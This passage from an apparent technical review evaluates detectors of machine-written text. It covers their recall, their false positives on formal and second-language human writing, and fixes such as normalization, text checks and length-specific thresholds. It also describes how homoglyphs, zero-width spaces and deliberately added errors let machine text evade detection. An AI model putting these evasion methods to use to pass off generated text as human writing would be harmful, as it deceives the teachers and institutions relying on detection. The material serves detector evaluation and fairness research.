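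| Detector | Recall, all texts | Recall, character edits | Human texts flagged (of 7,521) | Highest FPR bound | Recall with Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 14.5% | 22.4% | 8 | 1.05% | 4.5% |
| Log rank | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5 | 0.77% | 3.3% |
| LRR | 8.8% | 9.2% | 5 | 1.05% | 3.0% |
| Telescope | 0.2% | 0% | 11 | 1.31% | 0.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, normalized | 60.3% | 62.2% | 21 | 1.44% | 0.2% |
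| Binoculars | 41.3% | 3.1% | 7 | 0.91% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, normalized | 50.5% | 59.2% | 7 | 0.91% | 1.3% |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 62.2% | 8 | 0.91% | 14.3% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 82.8% | 99.0% | 7 | 1.20% | – |

NormDetect has the highest recall of the detectors that stay within the false-positive limit, 2.3 points above a version of Binoculars that clips surprising tokens. Fast-DetectGPT catches more machine text only because it wrongly flags more human text. When both thresholds are set to flag 21 human texts, NormDetect and Fast-DetectGPT have about the same recall.

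The trained DeBERTa classifier performed much better than its failure to meet the limit suggests. It caught 82.8% of machine texts and flagged seven human texts, one fewer than NormDetect. It exceeded the limit because two of those seven were film reviews, and it would have passed with only one. But its recall may be lower on text from new generators, because its training texts came from the same models as the test texts.

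DeBERTa also did better on raw text than on cleaned text, where its recall was 77.8%. It has probably learned to treat strange characters as a sign of machine writing. That works on RAID, but such a classifier might also flag human writing that contains them.

### Lower recall with newer scoring models

Replacing the 2023 Falcon pair with Gemma-4-12B reduced normalized Binoculars' recall from 50.5% to 1.3%, and NormDetect's from 55.5% to 14.3%. The strict threshold accounts for only part of the drop. At a false positive rate of 1%, NormDetect recovered to 41.3%, but normalized Binoculars stayed below 10%. One possible explanation is that Falcon, which dates from the same period as RAID's generators, predicts their text better than a 2026 model does.

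With the Gemma pair, the procedure also set κ to 1, which gives the Binoculars score no weight and leaves NormDetect as a trained classifier that uses likelihood statistics. With the larger Gemma-4-31B, this setting reached 20.7% but exceeded the FPR limit on Reddit posts. A weight of 0.2 stayed within the limit and reached 9.5%, compared with 7.7% for normalized Binoculars. With two other recent pairs, from Mistral and Qwen, the blend had no advantage when both detectors flagged the same number of human texts.

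### Names, code and other scripts

A larger table of look-alikes reverses more substitutions but also changes more text that had none. Shill and Nandi compared their own table of 47 characters with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 characters that map to basic Latin ones. The small table altered 2.8% of RAID's unedited documents and the full list altered 15.3%. The full list also increased false positives for four of nine detectors, while the small table increased them for none. Some of the full list's mappings produce the wrong letter, such as turning a look-alike of capital "I" into a lower-case "l".

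But the small table reversed 99.3% of the substituted characters in RAID and only 61.8% in the benchmark DetectRL, where the full list reversed 98.0%. A table that works on one benchmark may therefore miss many of the characters in another.

*NormDetect* warns that a fixed table also rewrites characters in people's names, web addresses and code. Exempting web addresses, code and numbers made no difference to its results, but RAID is English prose with little code. The changes could matter more in technical writing. For example, NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", which means something else. Mady and colleagues' version also strips accents, so "José" becomes "Jose". A detector can limit the damage by cleaning only the copy it scores.

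Normalization can damage text in other scripts. Shill and Nandi's table would change four of the six letters in "Москва", the Russian name for Moscow, to Latin and leave the other two in Cyrillic. The mixed word splits into rare tokens, as "committee" did. Deleting all format characters also removes the invisible joiners that Persian and several Indian scripts need for correct spelling. Mady and colleagues tested only English and call the effect on non-Latin scripts an open question.

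## Human writing that is edited, formulaic or in a second language

Plain, correct and conventional prose contains few surprising tokens, whoever wrote it. Detectors may therefore misclassify human writing as machine-written when it is formal, edited, based on a template or written cautiously in a second language. The risk varies greatly between detectors.

### What makes human writing predictable

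Common words have low surprisal in most contexts, so a writer who prefers "important" to "momentous" lowers the text's mean surprisal. Fixed phrases lower it further, because after "on the other" a model assigns most of the probability to "hand". Set document structures have a similar effect over a longer range, since a report that has covered its aims and methods will probably turn to its results. Correcting mistakes removes some of the most surprising tokens.

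A small vocabulary doesn't by itself make human writing predictable to a language model. In a sample of 200 human and machine texts, Creanga and Dinu found that the human texts compressed better, to 54% of their original size against 59% for the machine texts, which suggests more repetitive wording. Yet the human texts had higher perplexity under GPT-2, at 40.0 against 30.2, which can happen when people repeat words in places where the model gives them low probability.

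Current generators write very predictably, which puts polished human writing at risk of being flagged as machine-written. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, found that between 74% and 98% of output from commercial models of 2025 had a lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer. A detector that ranks texts by predictability alone will place the most conventional professional writing closest to machine output.

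### Formal writing under different likelihood scores

Smirnov also tested whether formal human writing looks more machine-like than informal human writing on likelihood-based scores. The table gives the AUROC for formal against informal texts, where a value above 0.5 means that formal texts tend to look more machine-like.

| Score | Formal text looks more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Mean log rank | 0.907 |
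| Share of tokens that rank first | 0.870 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

Smirnov explains the difference by comparing these scores with the ideal test, which is a ratio:

Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human)

A model is likely to write a careful, formal sentence, but so is a careful person, so the ratio of the two probabilities need not be high. Mean surprisal serves as a proxy for the model's probability and leaves out the person's, so a detector that relies on it treats any typical text as evidence of a machine. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT partly compensate by adjusting for the surprisal expected at each position. When Smirnov moved step by step from the plain likelihood to an adjusted score, the excess of flags on formal writing fell steadily to zero.

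The expected surprisal still comes from a language model, not human writers, so the adjustment is only a rough substitute for p(x | human). Like any AUROC, these values are also a poor guide to errors at a strict threshold.

### Formal writing under trained classifiers

Trained classifiers can have the same fault even if they don't calculate surprisal. Smirnov trained one from the language model ELECTRA, and at its default threshold it flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. A threshold meant to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% still flagged 40% of the essays. At a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources, that share was only 5.5%. But a threshold that caught 90% of the output of unfamiliar generators also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

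Smirnov argues that both problems arise because the underlying language model already distinguishes typical from untypical text, and training mostly amplifies that distinction. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts for typicality, as measured by the classifier's internal representation, AUROC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The classifier therefore relied mostly on typicality to detect text from new generators, and typicality also made formal essays look machine-written. None of the remedies Smirnov tried removed the false positives while preserving detection of new generators.

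Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa-based classifier had an even higher error rate, flagging 76.3% of human-written arXiv abstracts as machine-written at its default threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives but cut recall to 1.2%.

Commercial classifiers did far better on the same kind of writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any, although the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. On 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology.

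In the recent sample, both detectors tended to give higher scores to texts with larger shares of words of ten or more letters and of words on a standard academic vocabulary list, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Karr and colleagues treat such wording as a risk factor for false positives. But they pooled the original abstracts with rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, so the correlations may largely reflect words that Gemini uses often. If academic vocabulary alone were enough to trigger a flag, some of the older theology abstracts should have been flagged too. Undisclosed AI use is a simpler explanation for the recent flags. When Gemini only polished the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%.

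Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied how strict instructions affect machine-written Russian text. Four models each wrote texts for 45 tasks with a target length of 1,200 to 1,800 words, once from a neutral brief and once from a strict editorial brief. The strict brief left mean surprisal almost unchanged, and the rise of 0.0125 nats could easily be chance. But it raised an index of machine-like style by 3.3 points out of 100, and a trained classifier's estimated probability of machine authorship by 0.05 on the 15 tasks where Kirichenko tested it. The brief therefore affected style and layout more than predictability. Because both versions were machine-written, the experiment can't show how a strict brief would affect a human writer's score.

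Kirichenko tested the classifier on 803 human texts. Its median false positive rate was 3.8% overall and 6.6% for scientific prose. All the formal texts in the collection were scientific, so the higher rate could come from the genre rather than the formality. When Kirichenko excluded template-based marketing texts from training but included them in the test set, the false positive rate rose to 31%.

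### Vocabulary and errors in second-language writing

A second-language writer's limited vocabulary lowers surprisal, while their errors raise it. Suppose a native speaker's passage has 100 tokens with a mean surprisal of 2.5 nats. A second-language writer covers the same points but replaces 20 of the words with common ones, each 2 nats less surprising, and makes four errors that each add 8 nats. The common words lower the total surprisal by 40 nats and the errors raise it by 32, so it falls only from 250 to 242 nats.

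| Version | Total surprisal | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 250 | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| Second-language writer, eight errors | 274 | 2.74 | 15.5 |
| Second-language writer, four errors | 242 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| Second-language writer, errors corrected | 210 | 2.10 | 8.2 |

In this invented example, the detector rates the writer who makes many errors as more human than the native speaker, and the writer who has removed every error as the most machine-like. A careful, fairly advanced writer with a modest vocabulary is therefore more likely than a beginner to be wrongly flagged as a machine.

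Smirnov found that minimal grammar corrections to non-native essays raised a trained classifier's probability of machine authorship by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for fluent native writing. Similar edits to *New York Times* articles, which had little to correct, made almost no difference, so editing alone did not cause the rise.

### The TOEFL essays of 2023

Most discussion of bias goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of these essays as machine-written, compared with 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

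Of the 91 essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) wrongly gives this as the rate for a single detector, which makes the result look considerably worse than it was.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native. The average share flagged as machine-written fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Vocabulary is the more likely cause of these opposite changes, since perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones. ChatGPT's involvement can't explain the difference, because it edited both sets.

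The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence because the writers differed in age and task as well as language, and the American children may have made more spelling mistakes, which raise surprisal. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. They found some support in 1,574 papers submitted to a machine learning conference before ChatGPT's release and later accepted. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.035).

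### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

Comparing two versions of the same document avoids the differences between groups of writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to the editing company Wordvice between 2018 and 2025, and the versions its native-speaking editors returned. One of the three researchers works at Wordvice. Company policy banned AI rewriting but let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors. The median document had 950 words, and the text that editors deleted and added typically totaled 17.5% of a document's original length.

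The FPRs in the table cover the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, when language models could have written very little of the text. The effect size is the average shift across all years, in standard deviations. A plus sign means editing raised the score Park and colleagues treat as machine-like.

| Detector | Type | FPR before editing | FPR after editing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | likelihood-based | 99.6% | 99.7% | +0.16 |
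| Mean log rank | likelihood-based | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.24 |
| Entropy | likelihood-based | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.40 |
| GLTR | likelihood-based | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.30 |
| LRR | likelihood-based | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.16 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | likelihood-based | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.18 |
| LastDE+ | likelihood-based | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.24 |
| DivEye | likelihood-based | 2.1% | 0.9% | +0.15 |
| BiScope | likelihood-based | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.45 |
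| Binoculars | likelihood-based | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.05 |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.31 |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.24 |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.09 |

Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same years, including 88.3% for RADAR before editing. The direction of change differs only for DivEye.

The rates near 100% reflect the cut-offs more than the manuscripts. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating the detectors. For mean log-likelihood, this flags any text with a mean surprisal below 5 nats, or a perplexity below 148. Average human text is far below that. For Fast-DetectGPT, the cut-off is 0, which is close to the scores Bao and colleagues found for ordinary human text, so a high FPR is unsurprising there too.

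The low rate for Binoculars is no more reliable. The paper's conversion formula treats a higher ratio as more machine-like, the reverse of the original method. The average converted score corresponds to a ratio of about 0.91. If this is the ordinary Binoculars score, the average manuscript was just above the published threshold of 0.901, and the detector could have flagged a large share of the manuscripts under its normal rule.

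The shifts are more informative, because each compares a document with its own edited version on the same scale. Nearly all the likelihood-based scores moved towards "machine", as expected when errors are removed. For log-likelihood, log rank, entropy and GLTR, heavier editing correlated with larger shifts (0.26 to 0.34). Scores from two of the three trained classifiers moved towards "human". Park and colleagues don't establish why, but their edits went well beyond grammar. Grammar edits slightly lowered RoBERTa's machine score, while changes to sentence structure raised it, so Smirnov's result on grammar correction doesn't hold for every classifier.

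With so many pairs, even trivial shifts are statistically significant. Only seven detectors reached an effect size of 0.2, the usual minimum for a small effect: log rank, entropy, GLTR, LastDE+, BiScope, MAGE and RADAR. The first three already flagged almost everything, so their classifications could hardly change, and BiScope's FPR changed by less than one point. Fast-DetectGPT fell just short of 0.2, but its FPR rose by more than five points because many manuscripts were near its cut-off. Effect size alone is a poor guide to how many more human-written manuscripts a detector would flag.

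Editing changed false positive rates less in documents from after 2022. It lowered MAGE's rate by 13 percentage points in the earlier documents but only 3.1 in the later ones, and raised Fast-DetectGPT's by 5.4 points in the earlier documents and 1.6 in the later ones. The later changes may be smaller because authors were submitting drafts that an AI tool had already polished.

### How far the claim of bias holds

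The evidence of bias against non-native English writers is strongest for the detectors of early 2023, used at their default thresholds on exam essays. Later work supports such a bias in some detectors but not all. Kirichenko's literature review cites a 2026 comparison by Stowe and colleagues of sixteen systems, in which essays by English learners were more often labeled machine-written. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) calls the 2023 dataset small and concludes that carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased against non-native writers.

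A fair test would compare native and second-language writers on the same task, at a threshold that rarely flags the native group. Liang and colleagues had a poorly matched comparison group, and Park and colleagues had no native manuscripts at all. Pangram and GPTZero performed well on older abstracts, which is encouraging, but Karr and colleagues didn't examine multilingual writers separately.

The classifier also flagged most of Smirnov's formal essays, even though native speakers wrote them, which complicates the use of the word "bias". The immediate cause seems to be predictable writing, whatever the writer's first language. Hans and colleagues likewise describe the Binoculars score as a measure of how likely it is that a similar model could have generated the text. A detector that treats all predictable prose alike will still flag second-language writers' work more often if they write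 more predictably on average. The same could apply to autistic writers, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

### Personalized writing and feature inversion

When a model imitates a particular author, the human writing can be more predictable than the imitation. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three open models further on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model then continued passages from its author's books, given the first 30 tokens. In a second test, four larger models imitated bloggers, given one to three of their posts. All the likelihood-based detectors used GPT-J as the scoring model. The table gives some of the AUROCs, with those for ordinary ChatGPT text for comparison.

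| Machine text | Mean log-likelihood | LRR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general texts | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, blogs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, blogs | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, literature | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Phi-4, literature | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, literature | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Fast-DetectGPT scored the real author's text as more machine-like than Qwen's literary imitation in 91% of pairs. Trained classifiers lost most of their ability to tell human from machine text, but they did not reverse the ranking. The AUROC of one based on RoBERTa fell from above 0.99 on general texts to 0.53 on literature and 0.65 on blogs.

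Gao and colleagues call this the feature-inversion trap. They looked for a feature that reverses between general and personalized text in the internal activations of GPT-2. Let v_G be the activation for a machine text minus that for a human text in general writing, and v_S the same difference in personalized writing. They chose the direction w, of length 1, that minimizes

Σ (w · v_G)(w · v_S)

A negative product means that machine text lies on opposite sides of human text in general and personalized writing. A search for the most inverted direction could find one by chance, so the direction was checked against the detectors' results. Across 45 test sets, the further machine text lay above human text along this direction, the lower the AUROC of six of the seven detectors, with rank correlations stronger than −0.77. The exception, entropy, did badly on general text and better on literature.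 The detectors also separated meaningless shuffled texts that differed along this direction, but not texts that differed along an unrelated one.

The feature seems to reflect how varied a text is. Human text is usually more varied than machine text, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals.

Imitation may be only part of the cause. The literary generators were base models sampling at a temperature of 1, and Dubois and colleagues found that base models under similar settings can produce text more surprising than human writing even when they aren't imitating anyone. The human passages also came from classics that GPT-J probably saw in training, which would lower their surprisal. Running the same base models without the extra training on each author would have separated these explanations. The effect was weaker in the blog results, which came from chat models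 and little-known writers, although GPT-4o's imitations still reversed mean log-likelihood and LRR.

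## Checks on the text before its score is trusted

A likelihood-based detector gives a score to any text, including one with a long refrain or an invisible character after every letter. A text check looks for such features directly, with a count or a small classifier. This helps show whether the text resembles those used to set the detector's threshold.

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2023), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, defined several such checks for tweets. They used the checks to penalize garbled output while training a generator against a detector. They set the limits by trial and error and don't report how many human tweets would fail. Limits that were too strict could make the training fail. In a detector, strict limits make more human writers fail the check. Schneider and colleagues dropped all the checks below for news articles, so their limits are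 at best a starting point for short posts.

### Repeated words and phrases

Under Schneider and colleagues' rule, a tweet fails if it repeats the same word more than twice. Almost any longer text would fail, since about one English word in 20 is "the". Longer texts need a measure that doesn't grow with length, such as the share of words in phrases that have already occurred.

Compression also measures repetition, because a program such as gzip stores a repeated string once and then refers back to it. La Cava and Tagarelli compressed texts from RAID. The human texts shrank by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 on average, depending on the domain, and the machine texts by 4.3 to 7.4, probably because the output of older models contains loops. GPT-3's texts in a related sample shrank by a factor of only 2.4 to 3.0, about the same as human writing. A repetition check can therefore find looping output, but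 it is of little use on ordinary machine text.

A check for repetition mainly prevents false accusations of machine writing when repeated tokens lower a text's score. The texts that fail this check will include songs, prayers, speeches, contracts and recipes.

### Special characters

Schneider and colleagues allowed special characters to make up at most 25% of a tweet. The limit is meant to exclude text that the tokenizer breaks into fragments. RAID's texts with zero-width spaces would exceed it if the count included invisible characters, which make up about half of each text. A count of special characters would miss a Cyrillic "о", which is an ordinary letter, but a search for words that mix two alphabets would find it.

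A dictionary check would find it too, because no English dictionary lists "committee" with a Cyrillic letter. Schneider and colleagues required at least 25% of a tweet's tokens to be in a dictionary, and kept the minimum low because tweets contain so much slang. A text with one misspelt word in ten easily passes that check.

Computer code, formulas and tables can fail a special-character check, and lists of names can fail a dictionary check. A stricter rule against any invisible character would also catch Persian text and some passages copied from web pages with hidden hyphens.

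### Grammatical acceptability

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) is a collection of sentences that people labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Schneider and colleagues scored tweets with a classifier trained on CoLA and penalized those that scored below 40%. They used a threshold of 30% for their larger generators, which were harder to train.

This check is meant for machine text that a detector misses because errors have raised the text's surprisal. It could also catch the ungrammatical sentences that a strong repetition penalty or a high temperature produces. But CoLA's labels concern grammar, so text with only spelling errors may pass.

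A longer document also needs a rule for combining its sentence scores. If three sentences score 95% and five score 20%, the average is 48%, which is above a 40% threshold even though most of the sentences are below it.

Second-language writers, people who write in dialect and poets could all fail a check for ungrammatical wording. Likelihood-based detectors seldom accuse people who make many errors, so an institution that treats poor grammar as suspicious exposes these writers to a new kind of false accusation.

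### Minimum length

Short texts give noisy scores, but the minimum usable length depends on the detector. Binoculars works much better on 50-word texts than Fast-DetectGPT does. La Cava and Tagarelli call extremely short texts an open challenge for all existing detectors.

The length check should count words rather than tokens, and should run after any cleaning, because invisible characters can multiply the number of tokens. It should also leave out repeated passages, which add length but almost no evidence. A minimum length excludes many forum posts, exam answers and poems. This protects their writers from an unreliable verdict, but it also lets short machine-written texts go undetected.

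### What a failed check means

A threshold's false positive rate (FPR) is measured on a set of human texts. If few of them had a refrain or many errors, the FPR for human texts with either feature is unknown. A failed check is a warning that the text may have one of these features.

Failing a check would be evidence of machine authorship only if machine texts failed far more often than human texts. Suppose that 10% of submissions are machine-written, and that 6% of machine texts and 5% of human texts fail. The probability that a failing text is machine-written is then 11.8%, barely above the initial 10%. A sentence repeated for a whole page may be much stronger evidence, but a rule that uses such repetition to identify machine text is itself a detector, and its false positive rate needs to be measured on human texts that include songs.

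An institution can respond to a failed check in three ways:

- **Reject the text.** A website can reasonably ask a writer to resubmit a post without invisible characters. It shouldn't record the failure as a finding of machine authorship.
- **Repair the text and score it again.** This suits damage that software can undo. Unicode normalization restores altered characters, and deleting the later copies of a refrain removes the copied tokens. Correcting grammar is riskier because it changes the wording that the detector is judging and can make human writing look more machine-written. The human texts that set the threshold need the same repair.
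- **Withhold a verdict.** Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes systems that pass a doubtful case to a human expert, a stronger model or a further round of data collection.

Withholding verdicts reduces errors but leaves some cases undecided. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which concerns models that match images with text, defines the two quantities involved:

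coverage = Σ gᵢ / N and risk = Σ gᵢeᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Here N is the number of cases, gᵢ is 1 if the system decides case i and 0 if it abstains, and eᵢ is 1 if its decision would be wrong. Suppose a detector would wrongly flag 12 of 1,000 human essays, and 60 of the 1,000 fail a check, including 8 of those 12. If the detector withholds a verdict on the 60, coverage falls to 94% and it wrongly flags 4 of the 940 essays it decides, so the risk falls from 1.2% to 0.4%.

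The undecided cases may be unevenly spread across groups of writers. If 50 of the 60 essays come from a group of 200 second-language writers, coverage is 75% for that group and about 99% for everyone else. The benefit of withholding a verdict disappears if teachers read "no verdict" as a sign of guilt. Machine-written texts that fail the checks also go undetected unless somebody reviews them. *NormDetect* recommends human review even for texts the detector flags.

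### A song lyric and a machine paragraph

In this invented example, a detector flags any text with a perplexity below 7. One text is the human-written song from the discussion of repetition, whose refrain occurs four times. The other is a machine-written paragraph of 150 tokens. Its mean surprisal was 1.70 nats until somebody introduced six errors, each adding 8 nats to the total, which raised the mean to 2.02.

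| Measure | Limit | Song lyric | Machine paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | at least 100 words | 190 | 120 |
| Words in repeated phrases | at most 20% | **38%** | 0% |
| Special characters | at most 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Sentences below 40% acceptability | at most half | 20% | **63%** |
| Perplexity as submitted | flagged below 7 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Perplexity after repair | flagged below 7 | 12.2 | 5.5 |

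Without the checks, the detector gets both texts wrong. It flags the song and misses the machine paragraph.

The song fails only the repetition check. Deleting the three later refrains leaves about 120 words, which is still enough to score, and raises the perplexity to 12.2, so the detector no longer flags it. If the song were famous, the scoring model might predict the lyrics well because it was trained on them, and deleting the refrains would help less.

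The paragraph fails only the acceptability check. Correcting its errors would lower its perplexity to 5.5, and the detector would then flag it. But correcting the second-language essay described earlier, which has eight errors, also lowers its perplexity, from 15.5 to 8.2, close to the threshold. Unless the threshold was set using corrected human texts, it is safer to withhold a verdict on the paragraph and ask a person to judge it.

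### Separate thresholds for different lengths

A minimum length treats texts of 101 and 1,000 words alike. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, instead gave each range of lengths its own threshold. They used conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from the ranking of human scores:

1. Score n human texts so that higher values look more machine-like, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
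2. Choose the highest acceptable FPR, α.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag a new text only if its score is above the threshold.

If a new human text comes from the same source as the other n, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so its probability of scoring above the threshold is at most α. With 999 human texts and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest human score. With 998 texts, the formula gives position 999, which doesn't exist, so the detector can't flag anything.

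Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tended to get more machine-like scores, so a single threshold strict enough to avoid flagging long human texts misses many short machine texts. They grouped 5,000 human texts per dataset by length and calculated a threshold for each group. The table shows recall at a permitted false positive rate of 0.5%, first with a single threshold and then with a separate one for each group.

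| Dataset | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 28.5% → 73.3% | 43.1% → 61.2% |
| RealDet | 70.2% → 84.3% | 51.2% → 69.3% |
| M4 | 55.4% → 62.7% | 54.8% → 58.6% |
| RAID | 64.2% → 66.1% | 63.1% → 63.6% |

The gains are large on MAGE and on RealDet, a collection that Zhu and colleagues built, but small on RAID. They also depend on how wide the ranges are.

The guarantee holds only if new texts resemble the calibration texts. Thresholds based only on BBC news, research abstracts or answers from one online forum produced higher false positive rates on other writing than thresholds based on mixed collections. Setting a separate threshold for each range of text lengths also doesn't protect a songwriter from being wrongly flagged if the lyrics are in the same range as ordinary prose. Zhu and colleagues strongly oppose using their detector's results as direct evidence for punishment.

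At an FPR of 0.1%, the method needs far more human texts, at least 999 in each range. *NormDetect* tested it on the normalized Binoculars score with 3,000 human texts. With ranges 100 tokens wide, most ranges held too few texts, so the method could never flag anything in them. Putting every text in a single range gave the best recall, 46.7%, but an ordinary threshold reached 50.5%. This result doesn't contradict the gains above, because at an FPR of 0.5% each range needs only 199 human texts.

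### GECScore and correct grammar

Some detectors change the text as part of scoring it. *Who Wrote This?* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposed GECScore, which uses a language model to correct a text's grammar and then measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. High similarity suggests that a machine wrote the text, on the assumption that people make more mistakes. By GPT-4o's count, human texts typically needed 10 to 30 corrections and machine texts fewer than 10.

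The similarity measure, ROUGE-2, counts the pairs of neighbouring words that the two versions share. A 300-word text has 299 such pairs, and correcting one isolated word changes two of them. Five corrections therefore give a similarity of 289/299, or 0.97, and 20 give 0.87.

GECScore averaged an AUROC of 0.986 on news articles and stories of at least 300 words from five models of the time. Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo as its scoring model, matched GECScore on stories but reached only 0.85 on news.

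Adding errors to a machine text can defeat this approach. If the text needs five corrections and somebody adds 15 more errors, its similarity falls from 0.97 to 0.87, the same as for a human text with 20 errors. A human text that needs only two corrections scores 0.99, so it looks more machine-like than the unedited machine text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that added errors could defeat GECScore but consider this impractical because the errors would spoil the text and harm the author's reputation. They also excluded human texts that a language model had corrected, although many people now write with such tools. Incomplete sentences are another weakness because the correcting model may finish them.

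GECScore can't be used to check a likelihood-based score, because grammatical errors push both towards a "human" verdict. The acceptability check treats similar evidence only as a reason to doubt the score.

### Luminol-AIDetect and shuffled text

Luminol-AIDetect, which La Cava and Tagarelli published in April 2026, compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling. The idea is that language models fit each word closely to its immediate context without planning the whole text, so shuffling should disrupt their writing more than human writing. The method shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence. It then calculates five features from the two perplexities, including their sum, difference and ratio. For each feature, it estimates whether the value is more typical of human or machine texts in the same domain, and it classifies the text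 by majority vote.

Comparing a text's perplexity before and after shuffling reduces the effect of errors. The logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities equals the mean surprisal after shuffling minus the mean surprisal before it, so if misspellings add 0.32 nats to both, the result doesn't change. The protection is incomplete because the sum of the perplexities still rises.

The method also discards a feature if its value would be very unusual for both human and machine text, and it gives no answer if it discards every feature. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that repetitive text, very short text or an unfamiliar domain can produce such values.

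On unedited RAID texts, Luminol-AIDetect missed 3.1% of machine texts with a reported false positive rate of 0.1%, and Binoculars missed 1.7% with a reported rate of 0.5%. The next table shows the share of machine texts missed after each of RAID's edits.

| Edit | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.6% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Zero-width spaces | 0.2% | 40.8% | 96.6% |
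| Synonym swaps | 31.6% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase | 18.7% | 13.8% | 17.1% |
| Wrong capitals | 16.0% | 5.8% | 17.5% |
| Extra spaces | 12.1% | 8.7% | 21.5% |
| Missing articles | 10.1% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Paragraph breaks | 6.8% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Misspellings | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| British spelling | 2.8% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Shuffled digits | 1.8% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Average | 9.4% | 22.0% | 32.7% |

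Luminol-AIDetect has the lowest average but beats Binoculars on only three edits. Normalization can repair two of those, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. Over the other nine edits, the two detectors have the same average, 11.4%.

These figures probably overstate how well all three detectors work. Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars missed about 20% of unedited RAID texts even at an FPR of 5%, so the two tests must have differed in their texts or settings. La Cava and Tagarelli also list different best settings for a low FPR and for a low miss rate, so a user may be unable to get both at once.

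Paragraph breaks may explain much of Luminol-AIDetect's apparent success on poems. The human texts all had a single paragraph, while the machine poems averaged 18.6 paragraphs of 1.6 sentences each. Luminol-AIDetect therefore shuffled the sentences of most human poems but often shuffled the words of machine poems, which is far more disruptive. The median ratio of the two perplexities was 14.2 for machine poems and 1.09 for human ones. In research abstracts, where machine paragraphs averaged more than six sentences, the median ratio was 1.29 for machine text and 1.30 for human text. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the ratios for abstracts were 1.33 for machine text and 1.22 for human text, so the signal may be real but much weaker than it appears in poems.

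*NormDetect* later reported much lower recall. No code was available, so the comparison used a reimplementation that was fitted to different texts and had a continuous score instead of the vote. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, the reimplementation caught 12.2% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 26 of 7,521 human ones, while Binoculars without normalization caught 41.3% and wrongly flagged seven. The original majority vote flagged 14.2% of the human texts used for calibration, far above the published 0.1%.

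## Scores that limit the influence of single tokens

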